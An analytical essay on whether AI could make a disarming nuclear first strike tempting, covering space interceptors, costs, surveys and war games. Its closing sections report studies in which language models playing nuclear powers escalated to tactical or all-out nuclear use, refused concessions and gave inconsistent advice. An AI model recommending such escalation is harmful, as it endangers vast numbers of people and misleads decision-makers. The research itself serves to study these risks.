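Interceptors in space could attack missiles earlier, before they release warheads or glide vehicles. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) explains that these interceptors are the most contentious part of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme. A missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be nearby when the missile takes off. Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that nobody had proposed a workable way to intercept missiles at this stage if they were launched from deep inside Russia or China.

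A disarming strike is much easier against a small country. North Korea has less territory to hide its launchers in, and Fetter and Sankaran think a defence against missiles that have just taken off might work there. FPRI warns that countries such as North Korea and Pakistan have been slow to recognise the threat to their mobile missiles. AI could therefore expose a small arsenal well before it exposed China's. An attacker would still have to consider the victim's other ways of hitting back, such as the North Korean artillery that can reach Seoul, just as the Soviet Union had to consider China's army in 1969.

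### Could an AI lead make it affordable?

Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country. At that price, the country could build a huge radar network, new missiles and about 100,000 interceptors in space. He estimates that this would take two to five years once a country had a large enough lead.

Launch and satellite costs have already fallen sharply without advanced AI, which makes the claim about costs more plausible. Carrying a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. A communications satellite cost $50 million in the 1990s, and its far more capable successor costs about $250,000.

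Pimpale's own evidence does not quite support a tenfold reduction, though. In the accounts he uses, from the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies' products would still cost 31 to 51% of what they do now. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching the rockets by about 70 to 80%.

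He replies that much of this expense pays for suppliers' intellectual work. An instrument for finding a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is a good point about specialised instruments, but it is less persuasive about propellant, metal and welding labour.

Comparing the price of one missile with the price of one interceptor also leaves out the interceptors that are too far away to help. If only one in 50 is close enough to a launch site when a missile takes off, the attacker needs 50 in orbit for every missile it wants to stop. At $100,000 each, those 50 cost $5 million, while the missile costs $1 million, so defence would again be more expensive.

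But if the first strike destroys 90% of the missiles on the ground, the victim has to build ten, at a cost of $10 million, to have one more survive. The attacker's $5 million is then the smaller expense, even after adding the cost of the extra weapons to attack the other nine. If the strike destroys only half, the victim can add a survivor for $2 million and still spend less than the attacker. These figures are invented, but they show that cheap interceptors do not remove the need to find the launchers and submarines, and that Pimpale's argument works only if the attacker is already very good at finding them.

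Time could be a greater obstacle than money. Pimpale puts the current American lead in AI at about seven months. If building the system takes at least two years, a rival that stays seven months behind will have AI as good as the attacker started with long before the system is finished. The plan therefore needs a lead that lasts for years. Pimpale expects that AI that helps improve itself could turn a small lead into a large one, and that greater secrecy would stop ideas leaking between countries.

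The rival would also notice 100,000 new satellites. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as something harmless, such as data centres in space, but admits that a spy could reveal the secret. A rival that saw interceptors going up would have several years to dig tunnels, build decoys and change how it operates its launchers. MacDonald's cheap countermeasures would be especially useful because the rival would not have to match the attacker's spending.

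Pimpale thinks the leading country would overcome these countermeasures faster than the rival could invent new ones. This might be true of software, but it is harder to see how better AI would reveal which of 20 tunnels contained a missile if no sensor could see inside. The attacker could strike all 20, but it would then again need far more weapons.

Loss accepts that AI cannot make success certain but worries that leaders might not insist on certainty. If an enemy attack seemed imminent, they might judge an improved ability to destroy launchers "good enough" to limit the damage. This danger could arise long before anyone could afford Pimpale's full system, and even with a leader who would never consider a surprise attack in peacetime.

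### Would fewer deaths weaken restraint?

Greater accuracy could also change how a leader feels about striking. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a hardened target grows with the cube root of its power, so a missile that lands twice as close to a silo needs about an eighth of the explosive power. Smaller explosions kill fewer people nearby, which adds to the reduction in fallout that Lieber and Press expect.

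In the rule for striking first, C is lower when the strike would kill fewer people. Suppose a leader's C is 40, and 25 of those points come from horror at how many people the strike would kill. If more accurate weapons reduced the 25 to 5, C would fall to 20. With a 99% chance of success, the leader would then strike if an enemy attack seemed 21% likely, compared with 41% before.

Small, accurate weapons work only when the attacker knows exactly where the target is. An attacker knows this for silos, but if it has only a rough idea of where a mobile launcher has gone, it must cover a large area with nuclear explosions. A whole disarming strike could therefore keep deaths to the tens of thousands, as Pimpale suggests, only with nearly perfect tracking. With poorer tracking, the attacker would have to choose between killing many more people and letting some launchers escape.

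Restraint may also depend on more than the number of deaths. The United States has had small nuclear weapons since the 1950s but did not use them in Vietnam or Afghanistan, even though its conventional bombing killed a great many people. This suggests that leaders treat nuclear weapons differently from conventional ones. But there were few good targets for nuclear weapons in those wars, as in Korea, so the United States gave up little by not using them. A chance to destroy a rival's entire arsenal would tempt leaders much more.

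An attacker might be able to avoid the nuclear taboo by using conventional weapons for part of the strike. CSIS cites technical studies that found accurate American cruise missiles could be about as effective as nuclear warheads against silos. The missiles currently cannot reach China's inland silo fields, and a war over Taiwan might use up the stock. Cheaper missiles with a longer range would remove both limits. A president could then attack a rival's nuclear forces without being the first to use a nuclear weapon, which might make the decision much easier, but any mistake could still bring nuclear retaliation.

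## Surveys and war games on striking first

There is no clear historical case of a leader turning down a disarming strike that was almost certain to work, but experiments can imitate the choice. Researchers describe a crisis, change the odds of success or the strength of one side, and see who attacks. Most participants are voters, students or professionals, and their choices have no real consequences, so their answers are better evidence of what makes a strike tempting than of how often a president would order one.

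### Public support and the odds of success

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) surveyed Americans about using nuclear weapons and varied how much better a nuclear attack would work than a conventional one. Respondents were far more willing to use nuclear weapons when they had an advantage in destroying a critical target. The public seemed to have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness. People who objected mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

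This is evidence that the nuclear taboo may not hold when a strike is very likely to succeed. If leaders resembled these respondents, C in the rule for striking first (the downside of even a successful strike) would be low, and better odds would remove much of their restraint. But the respondents were comparing nuclear weapons with conventional ones, while a leader who had located a rival's whole arsenal would be comparing a strike with waiting. The respondents also had no reason to fear that their own cities would be destroyed if the attack failed.

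The worry about precedent could apply even if an American first strike disarmed its target, because the other nuclear powers could still follow the American example and would have a new reason to fear the United States.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave Americans a modern version of the choice President Truman faced in 1945. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes the scenario, which a representative sample read as a news story in July 2015. Iran attacks an American warship after the United States imposes sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to Tehran, which would likely kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

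About 60% approved of the nuclear attack when it would kill 100,000 civilians. Almost as many approved when it would kill 2 million, Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017). A larger share approved of conventional bombing that would kill 100,000, so some people objected to the nuclear weapon itself.

More accurate weapons might weaken a leader's restraint by killing fewer people, but the number of deaths hardly mattered to these respondents. If presidents felt the same way, a lower death toll would not make them much more willing to strike. Kennedy's questions in 1961 about sparing cities suggest that at least one president cared more about deaths than the respondents did.

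Support for nuclear use also depends on how researchers ask about it. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. By 2015, only 46% called them the right thing to do. That same year, however, a clear majority approved of a similar attack on Iran in a hypothetical scenario where they had to weigh it against American lives. General disapproval of nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence of what people would support in a war.

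The Iranian scenario differs from a disarming strike partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Iran had also started the war, and people who believed in retribution were much more likely to support the bombing. A large majority of supporters said ordinary Iranians bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government. People who believe in retribution would have less to avenge in a preventive attack on a rival that had not yet attacked anyone.

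The main version of the story also had no peaceful way to end the war. Another version added a diplomatic option that would work equally well, and Sagan introduced its results to the Crimson as "the good news". Powell's argument that leaders who can concede have less reason to strike depends on such an option.

Sagan and Valentino consider their survey a conservative test, because a thought experiment cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of a real war. This is plausible for anger at an enemy. But a real president would also feel responsible for the deaths in a way that a survey respondent does not, and this could make the president less willing to strike.

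### Foreign opinion and politicians

The belief that foreign publics would react worse to a nuclear attack than the attacker's own public goes back at least to NSC 68, as Schwartz (2024) points out. Survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, tested this by varying which country used nuclear weapons. The scenarios included a war with Iran and a terrorist group with a deeply buried weapons laboratory. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country attacked than when their own government did.

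Many believers in restraint think fear of condemnation abroad makes up a large part of C. These results suggest that leaders may overestimate how much friendly countries would condemn them. A mistaken belief can still restrain a leader, but new polls could correct it during a crisis. But the evidence comes from only two countries, and none of the targets had nuclear weapons. People in Germany or Japan might judge an American attack on Russia or China more harshly, since retaliation could hit them.

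Surveys of people who hold power are rarer. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) questioned British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia. Different respondents read different Russian threats. Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. Some but not all tests also gave evidence that a threat worked better if Russia had automated the launch.

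The study measured reactions to threats, so it cannot show whether a politician would strike first. It is more relevant to an exposed state, which might automate retaliation to convince its rival that an attack would not be worthwhile. Members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. This is worrying because people like them would be closer to the real decision.

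Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is now unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering using nuclear weapons in a war. If they are right, a president today has less reason to fear the public disapproval that, in Winter-Levy's account, helped restrain leaders during the American nuclear monopoly. Sagan and Valentino's surveys provide much less evidence about a president's own scruples.

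*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, calls the evidence from such experiments impressive but argues that problems with the theory behind them make it a poor guide to the future. One is that people can give the same answer for different reasons. Someone who opposes a strike because it would kill civilians may accept a more accurate weapon, while someone who thinks no nuclear weapon is acceptable will not. A survey that counts both as opponents cannot predict what either will do when the technology changes.

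### American officials in Cold War games

War games let researchers watch people reach a decision together. Senior American officials played many Cold War games that included a possible nuclear war. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the declassified records and found that the players decided not to launch nuclear attacks. They wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

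A reliable disarming strike would remove the fear of retaliation and also the preference for conventional weapons, unless those could destroy the rival's arsenal too. Concern for reputation would remain. Pauly's study is therefore some evidence that C matters to people close to power, since the study's players resembled a president's real advisers far more than a sample of voters does.

The games cannot show whether reputation alone would have restrained the players, because they usually had other reasons to hold back. The same doubt applies to the archival evidence on Kennedy. Officials playing in front of colleagues may also have wanted to look responsible, though a president surrounded by advisers might feel a similar pressure.

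### Teams with an advantage and teams with a weakness

To separate the two sides of the problem, researchers need to give some players an advantage and others a weakness, then compare them. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran the game online, at the US Naval War College, and at other universities and military institutions in several countries. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience.

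Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons preemptively. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, and the game took about three hours.

The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. They told others that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some teams had the weapon and also faced one, and some did neither.

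| Team's position | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage only | 41% | 21% |
| Advantage and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, nine of the 97 teams did, and all nine had the cyber weapon. If the weapon had made no difference, the chance of all nine having it would have been less than 1%. Six of the nine teams included somebody with nuclear expertise, so expertise did not reliably prevent nuclear use, although the numbers are too small to show that expertise encouraged it.

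Of all the players in these experiments, the advantaged teams were closest to the position of a government that has found a way to stop its rival from retaliating. Most of them still held back, even though the neighbour had invaded and might have been about to attack. But they were the only teams that used nuclear weapons, and they were more inclined to plan non-nuclear attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Schneider and her co-authors blame overconfidence. They had told the teams that the cyber weapon had a "high probability of success", but that its effects would last for an unknown time.

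No team in the game had a 99% chance of disarming its neighbour. If an uncertain advantage tempted some teams, a more reliable one might tempt more. The experiment cannot show how many more, because the researchers varied only whether a team had the weapon.

The vulnerable teams did not behave as theories of use-it-or-lose-it pressure predict. In the second scenario, 48% of the players on teams with only the weakness said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. They were also the least likely to put their forces on alert. Several players explained that they doubted their weapons would work.

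This doubt limits what the result shows about AI and exposed forces. A government whose command system may have failed cannot be sure that an order to fire will reach its missiles. If a rival has located a government's missile trucks, the trucks can still fire until the rival destroys them, so the pressure to use them quickly could be much greater. About 20 teams probably played the second scenario with only the weakness. Under the formula for a run of refusals, 20 refusals in a row are compatible with a true rate of nuclear use as high as 14%.

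The vulnerable teams also took precautions that could start a war by accident. Many gave lower commanders authority to launch, or automated the launch. One team, which also had the cyber weapon, told commanders to fire nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked the command system, even without a nuclear attack. It planned to tell the neighbour about this order. China's 1969 alert carried a similar risk of accidental war.

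Nobody played the neighbour, so the game could not show how it would have reacted. An advantaged team might have planned a raid on a few missile bases to reduce the danger. A real government could have taken that raid as the start of a disarming strike and fired its remaining weapons.

### Why the public looked more willing than the players

Only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the most dangerous part of the Schneider game, compared with the 60% of surveyed Americans who approved of bombing Iran. The most likely reason is that the teams faced an enemy that could destroy their own country. They could also choose from 16 kinds of response, while the survey's main version offered an invasion or a bomb. Survey respondents also only had to approve of a president's decision, which is easier than making it.

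Discussion may also have helped, because one worried player could object before the team settled on a plan. An American president can order a nuclear attack without consulting a cabinet or getting anyone's agreement, so a real decision might not include that discussion.

Despite the gap, the surveys and the game suggest the same answer to the question that the historical record doesn't settle. In the surveys, support for nuclear use rose when nuclear weapons worked better. In the game, only teams with an advantage over the enemy's nuclear forces used nuclear weapons. Neither result fits well with the idea that a fixed moral barrier explains most of the restraint since 1945. Pauly's officials provide the best evidence on the other side, because some of their concerns would have applied even to a successful attack.

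### What language models choose

Governments are starting to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in military and diplomatic work. Even if a leader makes the final decision, a model could influence it by summarising intelligence or drafting options. Experiments on language models show what such advice might look like, but not how leaders behave.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

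All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's random accidents escalated a lesser step it had chosen. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, by the fourth turn of a crisis called First Strike Fear. In another game based on that crisis, Claude reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, the danger Schelling described, and it de-escalated.

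GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that expects to lose track of its rival's submarines also faces a kind of deadline, but the comparison is loose. The models often faced certain defeat when time ran out, and Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that contained them.

The results contributed to what *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) calls alarming headlines. The results of a second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), were less alarming. Eight models chose from fixed answers in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses in all. In the escalation scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear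 weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of choices in each of Payne's games. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made around 31 choices in each. If every choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. That is still only half the rate Payne found. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne's models were trying to win a contest against an opponent who kept escalating, while Jensen's answered a single question.

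The comparison also shows why a low rate of nuclear attack per decision can be misleading. A real crisis may require dozens of decisions, and restraint fails if any one of them is to launch a nuclear attack.

Neither study gave the same scenarios to human players. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier war game between the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. So it is not yet clear whether a language model would recommend a disarming strike more readily than a human adviser.

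Payne offers two explanations for the models' willingness to use nuclear weapons. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or the human taboo may be weaker than it seems because no crisis since 1945 has put enough pressure on it. The simulations cannot show which explanation is correct, but only the second would make past restraint a less reliable guide to what human leaders will do.

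### Whether a leader would trust the machine

Before striking first, a leader would need to believe an AI system's report that it had found every enemy weapon. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough. Leaders with this bias might accept a reported 99% chance of success even if no one had ever seriously tried to deceive the system. If they distrust machines, they might hold back even from a strike that would work.

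None of these experiments presented that claim to a head of state, but the Schneider game gives a hint of how people handle such information. The researchers described the advantage and the weakness in almost the same words, with the same uncertainty about how long the effects would last. Players took the uncertainty about their own weakness as a reason for caution, yet many acted on the advantage despite the same uncertainty. Among teams with only the advantage, 45% used the cyber weapon in the first scenario and 82% in the second. A president might be similarly quick to believe a report that the enemy's missiles were exposed, and slower to act on one that America's were.

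The players read about the cyber weapon in an intelligence handout and could not question the analysts. A real president could ask for evidence, bring in a rival agency or demand a test. Officials can also reject intelligence that contradicts what they already believe, as General Power did in 1961.

The vulnerable teams were willing to let a machine retaliate because they feared losing control of their own weapons. Automated retaliation is meant to prevent an attack, so their use of it does not mean they would have believed a machine's assessment that a first strike was safe.

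Language models often change their advice, which gives a leader a further reason for doubt. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of cases) than when advising the United States (10%).

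Even if a model's advice were consistent, it could still be unsound. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. If one model gives the same answer five times, that is closer to one adviser repeating an opinion than to five advisers agreeing.

Inconsistent advice could also help officials who had already made up their minds. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat or attack 20% of the time when asked the same question. An official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could then show the president only that answer.
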